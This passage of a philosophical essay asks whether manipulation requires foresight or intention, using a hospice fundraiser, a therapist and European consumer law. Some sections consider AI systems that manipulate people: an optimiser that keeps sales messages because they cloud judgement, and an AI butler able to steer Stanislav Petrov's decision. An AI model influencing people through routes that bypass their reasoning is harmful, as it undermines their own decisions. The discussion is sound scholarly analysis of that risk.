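The Daniel case comes from Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, who wanted a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention but still excludes accidents. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post introducing their work, they point out that the stranger influences Daniel's desires in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, yet she hasn't manipulated him. Their solution, in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), is to require that the behaviour occur partly because it tends to have this kind of influence.

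The stranger presumably sits opposite Daniel because the seat is free. Her effect on him doesn't help explain why she sits there, so she doesn't manipulate him, whatever she could have known. If she sat there because it makes him want to drink, she would be manipulating him.

When adults influence each other, the effect usually explains the behaviour because someone has noticed it and wants it. In those cases the test gives much the same results as an intention condition. But an effect can also explain behaviour through trial and error. A toddler who gets sweets whenever he sulks will sulk more often, without any idea how sulking works on his parents.

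The hospice charity could learn in the same way. Suppose it tries two scripts, each on 1,000 past donors, of whom 50 have recently lost a husband or wife. The charity has no record of who they are and could not reasonably find out. A plain appeal brings in an average of £20 a call, or £20,000. With the story about the man who died in pain, the other 950 donors give only £15 on average, or £14,250, but the 50 bereaved donors give an average of £400, or £20,000, because they are too upset to think. The story therefore raises £34,250. The charity compares the two totals and adopts the story.

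Nobody at the charity could have foreseen that the story would cloud anyone's judgement, so the knowledge condition implies that the callers who tell it aren't manipulating anyone. The account from Pepp and colleagues implies that the calls are manipulative, because the story would have lost to the plain appeal if it had not overwhelmed grieving people. I think the two approaches disagree most clearly in cases like this. The calls are hard to dismiss as an accident, because the charity keeps making them for the money that the clouded judgement brings in.

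The approaches also disagree about some people who do foresee the effect. The knowing fundraiser is practically certain that his story will overwhelm the widow, but he tells it only because it is next on his list. If the charity put it on the list for reasons unrelated to grief, its effect on grieving people doesn't explain why he tells it. So he isn't manipulating her by the explanatory test. Anyone who finds that too lenient has a reason to include foresight in the definition, at least as an alternative to that test.

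The test may also count too much as manipulation. Babies cry partly because crying has long driven parents to act before they think, and few people would say that a newborn manipulates anyone. One could answer that a cry usually gives parents an excellent reason to act, so it doesn't lead them astray. That answer works for crying from hunger, but less well for crying that keeps exhausted parents awake when nothing is wrong.

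### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, looks at what manipulators fail to care about. His current account has two tests:

1. The influence must aim at a particular goal.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to the target must not be what explains the choice of means.

The stranger on the train fails the first test, since she isn't trying to affect Daniel. But Klenk doesn't think the aim has to be in anyone's mind. A website that makes it tedious to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers from leaving, and he counts that function as an aim, whether or not any one person intended it.

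The second test asks why the influencer chose this method over others. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that a method reveals reasons when it makes a person more likely to act on the reasons she has because she recognises them. Arguments can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion that helps someone see what matters. To apply the test, he suggests, we can compare what the influencer did with what they would have done if they had aimed to reveal reasons. A mismatch suggests that the influencer was indifferent to revealing reasons.

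Klenk used to call this failing "negligence" or "carelessness", which makes it sound like a failure to foresee. But his manipulator may notice every risk, and would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. The purposeful fundraiser, who has read the obituary and chosen his story with great care, is negligent in this sense. A volunteer who wants donors to decide for themselves, but carelessly sends them the charity's accounts for the wrong year, is negligent only in the ordinary sense. Klenk eventually switched to "indifference" because the older words suggested that manipulators are lazy, when they often plan very carefully.

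To decide whether the blamelessly ignorant fundraiser manipulates the widow, we need to know why he tells the story, since what he could have foreseen doesn't settle the question. He isn't manipulating anyone if he thinks donors should know what happens when a hospice can't afford a nurse, and would drop the story if it taught them nothing, but he is if he would happily read out something uninformative that raised more money.

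He would then also be acting manipulatively towards donors who listen calmly and weigh everything up. Klenk is defining manipulative action, which can fail, whereas Barnhill says in her draft that "manipulate" is a success term, meaning that you haven't manipulated someone until you have affected her.

This makes the account very broad. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning. He thinks she is manipulating them, since she would use something else if it worked better. But the voters get good reasons and assess them properly, so the route of influence is hardly defective. On this account, a barrister who argues soundly only because sound arguments win cases would seem to be manipulating the jury too. Klenk can soften this by denying that manipulation is always wrong, but many people will think the politician is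 insincere but hasn't manipulated anyone.

The account has the opposite trouble with sincere people. If Mike talks about being sick with fear because he thinks his fear is a reason for Janice to stay at home, he has chosen his words to reveal a reason to her. Klenk says Mike is manipulating her. To defend that, Klenk has to suppose that Mike would have kept up the pressure even if it revealed no reason to her, and we can't tell from the story whether he would have.

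### Joan's hidden motive

Kate Manne's *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014) presents a common counterexample to the idea that manipulators know what they are doing. Joan gives lavish gifts to relatives who neglect her, and this makes them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously want that. If Joan manipulates her relatives without realising it, a definition of manipulation that requires actual knowledge is false.

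The story doesn't refute a definition that requires only reasonable foreseeability, so we need to change it to test that definition. Suppose Joan grew up among people who often give each other extravagant presents and feel no debt. She has just married into a family who feel deeply indebted by such presents, and nothing would lead a reasonable newcomer to expect this. I doubt that many people would call her manipulative if she simply enjoys giving presents, but more would if, deep down, she is punishing her in-laws for ignoring her.

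Joan's motive changes the reaction, so her case is a better argument for recognising unconscious aims than for ignoring the influencer's mind. The knowledge condition can explain the case if it also covers people who aim at a defective route, consciously or not. Klenk can explain it too, because he thinks that people who sulk or charm without planning to are often consumed by the need to get what they want and don't care whether they are persuasive.

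One attraction of the foreseeability condition was that people could follow it by checking the evidence. An account that allows unconscious aims lacks this advantage, because Joan can't check a motive that she has hidden from herself.

### The same thing happens to the target

The widow's judgement fails and she loses her £2,000, whatever the man on the phone knew. If manipulation is something that happened to her, it is odd that his knowledge could determine whether it happened. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, makes a similar point with Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife has betrayed him. Othello's belief would be flawed in the same way even if Iago turned out to be a cyborg.

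Klenk gives the best reply in the same chapter, where he treats manipulating someone and being manipulated as needing separate definitions. He proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice, even a quite minor one, explains it in the right way. This lets us describe the widow's side of the call without first deciding what the fundraiser did.

Klenk's proposal also exposes a weak point in the objection. If Othello got exactly the same belief from a bad dream, his situation would be tragic, but nobody would say that he had been manipulated. So even a description of the target's side depends on where the belief came from, and the objection can't rest on the principle that the same experience always means the same verdict. A critic can still say that it matters whether the belief came from a dream or another person, but not what that person could have foreseen.

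Some experiments bear on this, though not very directly. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) studied how people judge someone who brings about an outcome after being manipulated by another agent. The first of their seven experiments replicated an earlier finding that people hold a manipulated agent less responsible. The other six tried to isolate which features of manipulation cause this reduction. It was largest when the manipulation bypassed the agent's mental states.

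Murray and Lombrozo attribute the results to the way one agent's mental states can change what an outcome depends on. A determined manipulator, for instance, would try something else if the first attempt failed, so the outcome depends less on what the target thinks. If that is right, the target's position depends somewhat on what the manipulator had in mind, at least as other people see it. But the importance of bypassing fits well with accounts that focus on the influence itself.

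But these are judgements about the person being influenced. From them we can infer how responsible people might think the widow is for her gift, not whether they think the fundraiser manipulated her. Someone could excuse her completely in all five versions of the call but consider only some of the callers manipulators. To test the knowledge condition, an experiment would have to keep the story and its effect the same, vary only what the caller could have foreseen, and ask separately whether he manipulated her and whether he is to blame. Klenk, writing in 2024, knew of only one set of studies, by Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis, that explicitly examined what ordinary people mean by manipulation. They found that judgements of manipulation's impact and seriousness vary with the context.

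### Proof and the reward for ignorance

States of mind are hard to prove, and a company that manipulates its customers is unlikely to write down how it expects to affect them. Klenk says several writers suspect that philosophers, and especially lawyers, have neglected manipulation for this reason. Foreseeability is easier to prove than intention, because outsiders can examine the evidence that was available.

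The rival accounts aren't obviously easier to apply. Klenk admits that purposes and aims can't be observed directly either. Applying the explanatory test means reconstructing why the charity uses a particular script. Even Barnhill's definition requires evidence about what went on in the widow's mind and what would have been ideal for her.

It is also doubtful whether problems of proof should affect the definition. Some murderers deny intending to kill, but we still think murder requires intention. Klenk distinguishes a narrow standard, on which a good definition captures all and only the real cases, from a broad standard that also considers the moral and practical consequences of using the definition. Problems of proof matter only on the broad standard, and Klenk leaves open how to weigh practical benefits against accuracy.

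A more serious worry is that if people manipulate only when they could have foreseen the effect, they have a reason to stay ignorant. The usual reply is to include the evidence they ought to have gathered, so a fundraiser who leaves a file closed on his desk can still count as a manipulator.

It doesn't deal with ignorance that is expensive to cure. Suppose a study of how the hospice story affects grieving people would cost £50,000, more than anyone could reasonably expect a small charity to pay. If one charity commissions the study anyway and learns that the story clouds people's judgement, it has to stop using the story, while a charity that doesn't commission the study can go on telling it without manipulating anyone. The more conscientious charity therefore ends up with less money and a greater risk of being called a manipulator.

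A defender can reduce this advantage by expecting more research from organisations that reach more people, and by treating published findings as something every charity should know. Some advantage will remain, because any limit on what people must investigate leaves something they may ignore to their benefit. The explanatory test handles the case better, since the second charity manipulates its donors if the story stays in use partly because it clouds their judgment. Barnhill's definition removes the advantage altogether, but it implies that a charity that has done everything anyone could ask may still be manipulating people.

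### Manipulation or blame

That last result seems harsh only if manipulators always deserve blame. A critic of the knowledge condition can deny that they do and say that foresight bears only on blame. On this view, the fundraiser who could not have known did manipulate the widow but has a complete excuse.

I think this is the strongest reply to the knowledge condition, because it explains the intuitions that make the condition attractive. The fundraiser's ignorance certainly seems important, and the critic agrees that it is. But the cook who mistook death caps for field mushrooms still poisoned her guests. Similarly, a driver can kill a pedestrian through no fault of his own, and we can excuse him without denying that he killed her.

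The reply also explains what the fundraiser should do when he finds out. He might ring the widow, apologise and offer to return the money. He could explain his call quite well by saying, "I manipulated you, and I'm sorry, I couldn't have known." If he had not manipulated her, he could still owe her something, but he would need to explain the apology differently.

The main answer is that "manipulate" already accuses someone. "He killed her, but he couldn't have known the brakes would fail" is an ordinary sentence, but "He manipulated her, but he couldn't have known what the story would do" sounds as if the speaker is taking back the first half. In this respect "manipulate" seems closer to "lie" or "steal" than to "kill", because someone who is innocently ignorant hasn't lied or stolen.

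The objection that people often use the word "manipulation" without condemning anyone doesn't show that people can manipulate others in complete ignorance. Klenk treats manipulation as a morally neutral concept and suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. In one of Barnhill's cases, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. These cases suggest that manipulation can be justified, but the parents and the nurse know what they are doing.

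The sulking toddler is a better example, because he knows that sulking gets results but not what it does to his parents' reasoning. If we ask what a reasonable toddler would foresee, he can never manipulate anyone, and if we ask what a reasonable adult would foresee, we are no longer judging him by what someone in his position would foresee. A knowledge condition that covers the effect on reasoning therefore either rules out manipulation by small children or needs an exception for them.

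Some words criticise without implying that anyone is at fault. An examiner whose standards drift as she gets tired marks the later papers unfairly, even if neither she nor anyone else could have noticed. "Manipulative" can work this way, as when people apply it to films and sales scripts without asking what their makers could have foreseen. Saying that a person manipulated someone is a much stronger accusation.

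So I find the answer from accusation fairly convincing for "he manipulated her" but unconvincing for "that script is manipulative". Even for people, it supports only the claim that something must be wrong with a manipulator's attitude or conduct, which need not be a failure to foresee the effects. A fundraiser who would say anything to raise money might deserve the accusation even if he could not have known that the widow was in mourning.

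### Verdicts on four cases

The table compares the accounts on four cases: the blamelessly ignorant fundraiser, Daniel's stranger, Joan, and an automated optimiser. The optimiser is a program with no instructions about how to sell. It tries different messages on shoppers and keeps whichever sells the most.

The optimiser shows how the explanatory test differs from Klenk's. Suppose it finds that a clear list of prices sells best. The list doesn't cloud anyone's judgement, so the program isn't manipulative on Pepp and colleagues' account. But it didn't select the list to reveal reasons, so it is manipulative on Klenk's. Klenk warns that, on his account, generative AI systems, which produce text and images, may all be manipulative by definition, and that this would blur the line between their legitimate and illegitimate uses.

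| Account | Fundraiser who could not have known | Daniel's stranger | Joan | Automated optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable foreseeability | No | No | Yes, because a reasonable person would expect the guilt | Depends on what the people who run it could have foreseen |
| Aim to lead astray (Noggle) | No | No | Only if unconscious aims count | No, unless a program can have such an aim |
| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | Only if recklessness just means too little concern | No | Yes, if she has too little concern for her relatives' own decisions | No, unless a program can have such attitudes |
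| Influence alone (Barnhill's wording) | Yes | Yes, which seems wrong | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes, when its messages cloud judgement |
| What explains the influence (Pepp and colleagues) | Only if the charity uses the story partly because it clouds judgement | No | Yes, if she gives partly because gifts cause guilt | Yes, when it keeps messages because they cloud judgement |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Only if he did not choose the story to reveal reasons | No | Yes, if she would use whatever got her attention | Yes, even when its messages are harmless |

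## When one party knows much more than the other

### A therapist and a friend

Colin, an anxious man, is offered a job in another city. A friend who would miss him says, "Imagine getting there and finding that you can't cope." Colin imagines it for three days, never compares the two jobs, and turns the offer down. Suppose instead that his therapist says it, and he reacts in the same way. She would also like him to stay, because she thinks he is making progress with her. Neither the friend nor the therapist is trying to stop him thinking clearly.

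Suppose too that anxious people often respond to such a sentence by going over the same thoughts repeatedly, and that therapists learn this in training. A reasonable person without the training might think there is a 10 per cent chance that Colin will respond this way, while a competent therapist might put it at 70 per cent. If the threshold in the formula for reasonable foreseeability is 25 per cent, the therapist meets the condition and the friend doesn't.

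In real life, the sentence would probably affect Colin differently depending on who said it. If a therapist said it, it would sound like a professional opinion that he might break down, so he would have more reason to take it seriously. To see what her knowledge alone contributes, we have to suppose that he ignores her profession.

The therapist's higher figure comes from her role. Pruss (2016) describes a sense of "should know" in which people should know whatever it is normal for someone in their role to know in those circumstances. For example, an engineer should know that a design needs more redundancy, and we can say so without looking into her history or state of mind. "Normal" should not mean "usual" here, because then a profession could lower its own standard by becoming lazy. Pruss also says that a man should have known that genocide is wrong, and presumably he would still say so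 if most of the man's neighbours had forgotten it.

In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) appeals instead to what other people may legitimately expect. He argues that someone can fail to meet such an expectation, and so should have known something, even if her evidence didn't put her in a position to know it. The negligent fundraiser had the widow's file on his desk, whereas a therapist who skipped the lectures on anxiety may have nothing in front of her that would reveal her mistake. Colin can still expect her to know better.

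These expectations can come from promises as well as jobs. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* mentions a pharmacist, whose professional norms require certain knowledge, and a person who has promised to look something up for a friend. If Colin's friend had promised to read about anxiety so that she could support him, and then hadn't bothered, she would be in much the same position as the therapist who skipped the lectures.

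A standard based only on roles also goes wrong when someone knows more than her role demands. Suppose the friend is herself a therapist, though not Colin's. Nobody expects professional care from her in the pub, but she knows how the sentence will affect him. It would be strange to say that she couldn't have foreseen it because she was only there as a friend. A sensible standard would hold her to what she knows or what others may expect her to know, whichever is higher.

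Whether we should call only the therapist a manipulator, and not the friend, depends on why the therapist meets the condition. If she remembers her training, expects the sentence to leave Colin unable to compare the jobs, and says it because she wants him to stay, "she manipulated him" seems fair. The friend, who didn't foresee that effect, was just clumsy. But if the therapist skipped the training and is as surprised as the friend would have been, most people would more readily call her a bad therapist than a manipulative one.

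*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* describes a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because he hasn't kept up with the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. Goldberg considers the doctor's belief unjustified because he has failed to meet an expectation that comes with his role. If he tells a patient that stress caused her ulcer, he has let her down badly. What he should have known affects how much we blame him, but he hasn't lied to her, because he sincerely believes what he said.

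One could reply that Colin went to a therapist so that he could lower his guard, and that she betrayed his trust through her ignorance. That is a good reason to think she wronged him more seriously than the friend did, and it may help to justify the heavier duties that law often places on the stronger party. But it isn't much of a reason to think she manipulated him. So whether someone manipulates or blunders can depend on what they actually know, while what they ought to have known seems to bear more on how much they are to blame.

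Knowing more doesn't in itself count against the therapist, since she also needs her knowledge to help her patient. Noggle says that a psychologist is practising therapy when she uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit his own beliefs about what he has reason to do. If Colin thinks trains are safe but can't bring himself to board one, she might condition him to want to. She foresees the effect and bypasses his reasoning, but she brings his desires into line with his judgement. She would meet the knowledge condition only if she also foresaw that her influence would lead him astray.

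### Special knowledge of the target

An influencer can also know a lot about a person without foreseeing what the influence will do. Todd discusses a case from Joel Rudinow in which a man stands at a fork in the road and sends drivers who ask for Pinsk to Minsk instead. Todd adds that the man might get a dollar for every car that ends up there. The man deceives the drivers, but it seems odd to say that he manipulates them. According to Rudinow, this is because he takes advantage of a goal they already have, whereas a manipulator changes people's goals.

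Todd tests this explanation by changing the lie. Suppose the man says that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so the drivers had better go to Minsk. This lie does change their goal, but they would probably still feel duped and not manipulated. Todd suspects that we hesitate to call this manipulation because the man uses no special knowledge of the drivers' situation or psychology. He relies on the general fact that people tend to believe what strangers tell them.

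The same suggestion covers the man who wears cologne on a date, and in 2013 Todd extended it to marketing. He says marketers typically target groups and exploit general facts about psychology, which may explain why some people find advertising morally problematic without thinking it manipulates anyone. This is a poor defence of an advertiser who uses one person's search history to choose what to show her.

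Special knowledge is a means of influencing someone, whereas foresight concerns the result. They are easy to confuse because both involve what the influencer knows. The man at the fork has no special knowledge of the drivers but is practically certain that they will go the wrong way. By contrast, suppose a colleague knows that Colin's father went bankrupt and mentions it while recommending a pension. He thinks it a useful lesson, so he uses special knowledge without foreseeing that the memory will send Colin into a panic.

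The knowledge condition makes foresight necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, so the man at the fork isn't a counterexample. His case does suggest that someone can deliberately and knowingly mislead people without "manipulation" being the natural word for it. Noggle would disagree with this, since he treats lying as a form of manipulation.

Special knowledge can't be a requirement for manipulation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts nagging as manipulative, and a teenager who nags for a new phone needs to know only that people get tired of nagging. Special knowledge works better as one mark of manipulation among several. Cohen's list of features includes "getting into the target's head". The special knowledge doesn't have to be accurate, either. Rudinow's own definition refers to playing on a "supposed weakness", so a manipulator can be wrong about what the weakness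 is.

Todd's other explanation of the cologne, that people on dates accept such tactics as part of the rules, depends on what the *target* can foresee and guard against, so it fails when one person knows much more than the other. Colin's date can make allowances for cologne, but Colin can't do the same for a technique that only therapists have heard of. So even if two influencers foresee the same result, the one whose methods are unfamiliar to the target has less right to say that the target accepted the rules.

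### Someone who can predict every response

In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Stuart Armstrong considers an influencer who knows far more than any therapist. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of five missiles in September 1983 and decided not to pass it on. Armstrong supposes that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. If somebody gave him the porridge to determine his decision, Armstrong would call it manipulation.

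Suppose Petrov has an AI butler. It has to serve him something, and letting him go hungry would also affect his decision. Armstrong argues that serving eggs isn't manipulation if the butler doesn't know the consequences, and that it doesn't become manipulation when the butler learns them. This seems right in ordinary cases too. A woman who thanks people because she is grateful doesn't become a manipulator when she reads that thanking people makes them more likely to help again.

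One commenter objects that knowledge matters more than this. If you give a child what looks like a water pistol, knowing that it fires a dangerous chemical, you are responsible for the deaths even though the child chose to pull the trigger. The commenter adds that the better you can anticipate a death, the closer you come to murder. This is a good point about responsibility, but responsibility doesn't imply manipulation. A butler who served Petrov the eggs knowing their effect might be to blame for a nuclear war without having manipulated him.

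The knowledge condition makes foresight necessary for manipulation, but not sufficient. If foresight were sufficient, a butler that could predict Petrov's response to anything would manipulate him by warning him about a fire, and also by keeping quiet about it. But the condition doesn't help separate the butler's innocent remarks from its manipulative ones. When the evidence settles exactly how Petrov will respond, the probability in the formula is 1 for every defective route and 0 for every sound one. The foresight requirement is then met whenever the route is defective, so it never excludes anything. For a perfect predictor, the knowledge condition therefore gives the same verdicts as an account based on the influence alone.

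That leaves only the defective route to distinguish manipulation from other influence, which it does quite well for speech. A fire warning gives Petrov a reason to leave, which he can assess, so the butler can foresee his response without manipulating him. Breakfast is a harder case because neither porridge nor eggs gives him any reason to report missiles or not to report them. Whichever the butler serves, its influence on him bypasses his reasoning. The butler has no neutral option, like the surgeon who has to put either the survival rate or the death rate first.

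Armstrong's solution depends on how the butler chooses. He wants an AI to understand its influence on us but ignore that influence when deciding what to do. So the butler might serve porridge because Petrov likes it. Armstrong calls this "a form of indifference", but it is almost the opposite of the indifference Klenk attributes to manipulators. Klenk's manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons, while Armstrong's butler doesn't care which decision Petrov makes.

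### Explaining things to someone who knows less

Indifference to its effects on people suits an AI that serves them better than one that teaches them. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that an AI can't successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. A good explainer notices where people are confused and tries a different way. Byrnes also points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, and someone who could predict every response would know which decision each version of the explanation would lead to. This complicates any rule that lets the explainer aim at the listener's understanding but not at her decisions.

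Armstrong makes a related point in another post, *How much can value learning be disentangled*. To explain something, a well-informed person simplifies it, leaves out details and emphasises whatever will help. A clever manipulator does the same, and can mislead people without saying anything false, just by choosing the order in which to present the facts. Armstrong concludes that there is no boundary between explanation and manipulation, though he thinks we can still recognise and rule out extreme manipulation.

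Experts face a version of this problem whenever a true fact is likely to confuse people. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a speaker argues for something she believes is true and justified, but leaves out correct evidence because she suspects it would mislead her listener. For example, Colin's therapist might know that people who move house are more likely to see a doctor about anxiety, mostly because they have to register with a new doctor anyway. She can foresee that Colin will misread this statistic if she mentions it. If she leaves it out, she is deciding for him what he gets to consider. Someone who knew less about Colin or the statistic could mention it or forget it without making that decision.

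A commenter on Armstrong's second post gives an example of true information doing harm, which can be illustrated with two slot machines. A player believes machine A pays back £1 a play on average and machine B pays back £2. In fact A pays back 50p and B about 67p. She is wrong about both, but she plays B, the better machine. Then someone who knows the true figures shows her a long, accurate record of B's payouts, and her estimate for B drops to 67p. Since she still thinks A pays £1, she switches to A and gets about 17p less per play on average.

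The player now has a more accurate picture of the machines but makes a worse choice. The commenter thinks that anyone who did this to the player intentionally would be manipulating her. It is hard to fault her reasoning about the record itself. The selection misled her because she did not know that the other person could have told her about A as well.

This case is a better argument for the importance of knowledge than the hospice call. If the other person had seen only the record for B, showing it to the player would have been honest and even generous, although she would have made the same switch. People who think the influence alone determines whether he manipulates her have to say that he does so in both cases or in neither. They could reply that the influence differs because he selected the evidence in one case and just passed it on in the other, but whether he selected it depends on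 what else he knew.

Telling people more can reduce the problem. Another commenter suggests that the butler could explain to Petrov how his breakfast will affect his decision, so that he can resist the effect if he wants to. The commenter admits that one can explain only so much to someone who understands far less. The butler would also know in advance what Petrov would do after hearing the explanation. But Petrov would at least decide with the breakfast's effect in mind.

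### Would they have chosen the same thing anyway?

Another fix is to set aside what the influencer foresees and look at how the target's choice depends on what she wants. A commenter on the Petrov post imagines asking an AI to help him choose shoes. He thinks the AI was probably manipulating him if he would have ended up with blue shoes whatever he had originally wanted. An honest adviser would tell him more about the shoes, and his choice would still depend on his preferences.

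Under this test, a perfect predictor can speak without manipulating. The butler can know that Petrov will trust the satellites if he is one sort of man and distrust them if he is another, and still tell him about the missiles without pushing him towards either decision. The test also explains why the man at the fork seems at least a little manipulative, since drivers end up in Minsk whether or not they wanted to go there.

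Another commenter offers a counterexample in which a shop assistant says, "We only have blue shoes in stock. Take it or leave it." A customer who needs shoes today will buy blue ones whatever colour she wanted, but the assistant may just be telling the truth. The commenter asks how we can distinguish manipulation from the effects of the truth.

We can compare the customer's choice with the one she would have made if she had known all the facts, but this test also needs some view about which facts the assistant owes her. His remark deprives her of something if there are red shoes in the stockroom, but not if the shop really has only blue ones, because she would then have bought blue ones anyway. The test is a clear improvement, but on its own it asks too much of speakers who know a lot. For example, the assistant may know that the shop next door sells red shoes and not mention it. A fully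 informed customer would have gone there, but few people would call him manipulative for not sending business to a competitor.

The test can also miss manipulation that uses people's preferences. Suppose a salesman finds out each customer's favourite colour and flatters her until she pays double for shoes in that colour. Customers who like red buy red shoes and customers who like blue buy blue ones, so the choice of colour depends on their preferences as it should, but the price they pay does not. Whether the salesman passes the test depends on whether we describe the choice as "red shoes" or "overpriced shoes".

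The person who proposed the test might not mind these objections much. When someone else pointed out that a manipulator could also interfere with our ability to imagine the alternatives, he replied that the test was his current best way of thinking about manipulation, not a watertight definition. It is useful as a way of thinking, especially when the influencer knows so much that asking whether they foresaw the effects doesn't help us identify manipulation.

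Byrnes doubts that any such repair will succeed. He thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation treats a person's will as uncaused, which lets us ask whether an action came from that person or from someone else. The better you can model someone, the less sense this idea makes, because you can see that even their deepest desires result from their biology and surroundings. A sufficiently well-informed AI would see people much as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance.

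This may be right about how people picture free will, but the distinction between sound and defective routes doesn't depend on that picture. A working calculator's answers have causes and we can predict them, but it still matters whether we press the keys or pour water into it. A widow who weighs up a gift calmly may be just as predictable as one who is too upset to think. Armstrong also notes that Petrov's freedom doesn't seem to depend on how much other people know about his decision. Historians know what he decided, and his decision is no less free because of that.

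### When the target knows more

The better-informed person can also be the target, as in Noggle's anecdote about students who used their attention to draw B. F. Skinner into the hallway. Skinner was famous for his research on how rewards shape behaviour, so he knew far more than his students about the technique they were using on him. The story is plausible but may not be true.

The students didn't need to know much. They foresaw that Skinner would drift towards the door and that he would have no good reason to do so. A student who had never read any psychology, and had only heard from last year's class that the trick worked, could have joined in and manipulated him just as much as the others. Skinner lacked only the knowledge that they had a plan. So general expertise matters less than knowledge of the particular influence.

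The students didn't even need to know which part of Skinner's mind they were affecting. Noggle counts the case as conditioning only on the assumption that Skinner didn't come to believe that his lecture was clearer or more interesting when he stood near the door. If he did believe this, he was reasoning from evidence the students had faked. The students could be sure that he was led astray either way, because they knew the lecture wasn't why they were looking up.

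The trick is just as manipulative even if Skinner, of all people, should have noticed it. Todd's point about dating doesn't apply to Skinner, because lecturers don't implicitly agree to let their students train them.

Sulking is a harder case, because people often learn it without any plan. The sulker in Noggle's example does have a plan. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks so that she will give his wish for Chinese food more weight than they both know it deserves. Another sulker, Owen, once went quiet after losing an argument and found that his partner gave in. It happened again, and now he goes quiet whenever he doesn't get his way. He has never thought about why it works and couldn't explain it if asked.

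Owen resembles Skinner as much as he resembles the students. By giving in, his partner has rewarded his silences and trained him to sulk. She might even have foreseen this, as most parents do when they give in to a toddler. But she wanted a quiet evening, and his habit of sulking is no use to her, so nobody would say she has manipulated him into it.

Whether Owen could have foreseen the effect of his sulking depends on how often he has done it. Suppose his partner normally gives in to him 30 per cent of the time, but would give in to his sulking 90 per cent of the time if sulking worked on her. A reasonable person in his place would at first put the chance that it works at 1 in 100. Each time he sulks and she gives in, the odds that sulking works triple. After four successes in a row, they have risen from 1:99 to 81:99, a probability of 45 per cent. The chance that his next sulk will change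 her answer is then 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 27 per cent. That is just over the 25 per cent threshold, whereas after three successes it was about 13 per cent. Trial and error can therefore give someone enough evidence to foresee an effect, even if he never learns anything about what causes it.

Owen still has to be able to see that the route is defective, but this is easy for an adult, because he hasn't said anything and so can't have persuaded her. He may not know whether she gives in because of guilt, fear or tiredness, just as the students didn't know exactly what was going on in Skinner's mind. A toddler who sulks for sweets may have noticed the same pattern as Owen, but he doesn't yet understand the difference between persuading his parents and wearing them down. The knowledge condition excludes him for that reason, not because he can't explain why sulking works.

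Other accounts treat Owen differently. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* counts influence as intentional manipulation when someone focuses on the outcome and neglects the fact that the influence is hidden. Owen's sulking is visible, but the paper allows for manipulators who hide only their intentions, as he does when he insists that he's fine. On this view, he is a manipulator as soon as he goes quiet to get his way, even if he has too little evidence to know whether it will work. Noggle is more lenient and thinks that people who sulk because they sincerely believe they deserve the attention aren't manipulating anyone. Under a knowledge condition, Owen's belief that his disappointments deserve attention doesn't excuse him, because he can see that his partner gives in without agreeing with him.

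The condition should therefore require fairly little knowledge. The influencer must be able to see that the other person will probably do, think or feel something because of him, and that he hasn't given her a good reason for it. He can see this without training, private information about her or an understanding of how the influence works. Colin's friend has known him for years and still doesn't see it, because she thinks she has given him something to consider.

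## How the law uses foreseeability in judging manipulation

Legislators and judges have chosen different standards from among those that philosophers debate. Some rules depend on what the influencer was aware of, others on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a few ignore the influencer's state of mind. One directive in European consumer law uses all three standards.

### Unfair commercial practices

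*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, sets out how businesses in the EU may treat consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is roughly the skill and care one can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the test considers the average member of that group instead.

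Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies a foreseeability test to practices that are likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee" this vulnerability, authorities must judge the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group.

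Suppose a company sends its customers a weekly letter about a collectable plate. The letter contains nothing false, and most people throw it away, but customers with early dementia forget that they have already bought the plate and order it again. If the company could reasonably be expected to foresee this, the authorities ask how the letter affects the average customer with dementia, and they will find a serious distortion. Otherwise, they ask how it affects the average consumer and will find no serious distortion. The letter is then lawful under the general test, even if customers with dementia keep reordering the plate.

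So foreseeability can decide a case, but only when the practice affects nobody outside a vulnerable group. Even then, foreseeability alone doesn't make the practice unfair, because the company must also have fallen short of professional diligence. Ondrejova (2025) treats reasonable foreseeability as one of several cumulative conditions. Nobody has to show that the company wanted the repeat orders, or that it knew which customers had dementia. The United Kingdom kept the foreseeability wording after leaving the EU, in a section of its 2024 consumer legislation that Better Regulation's *Meaning of "average consumer"* (2024) reproduces.

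Other parts of the directive use different standards. An Austrian travel agency stated in its brochures that customers could book certain hotels on certain dates only through the agency. The hotels had agreed to this, and the agency, like the blamelessly ignorant fundraiser, had checked everything it reasonably could. The hotels then broke the agreement without the agency's knowledge. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader has shown professional diligence.

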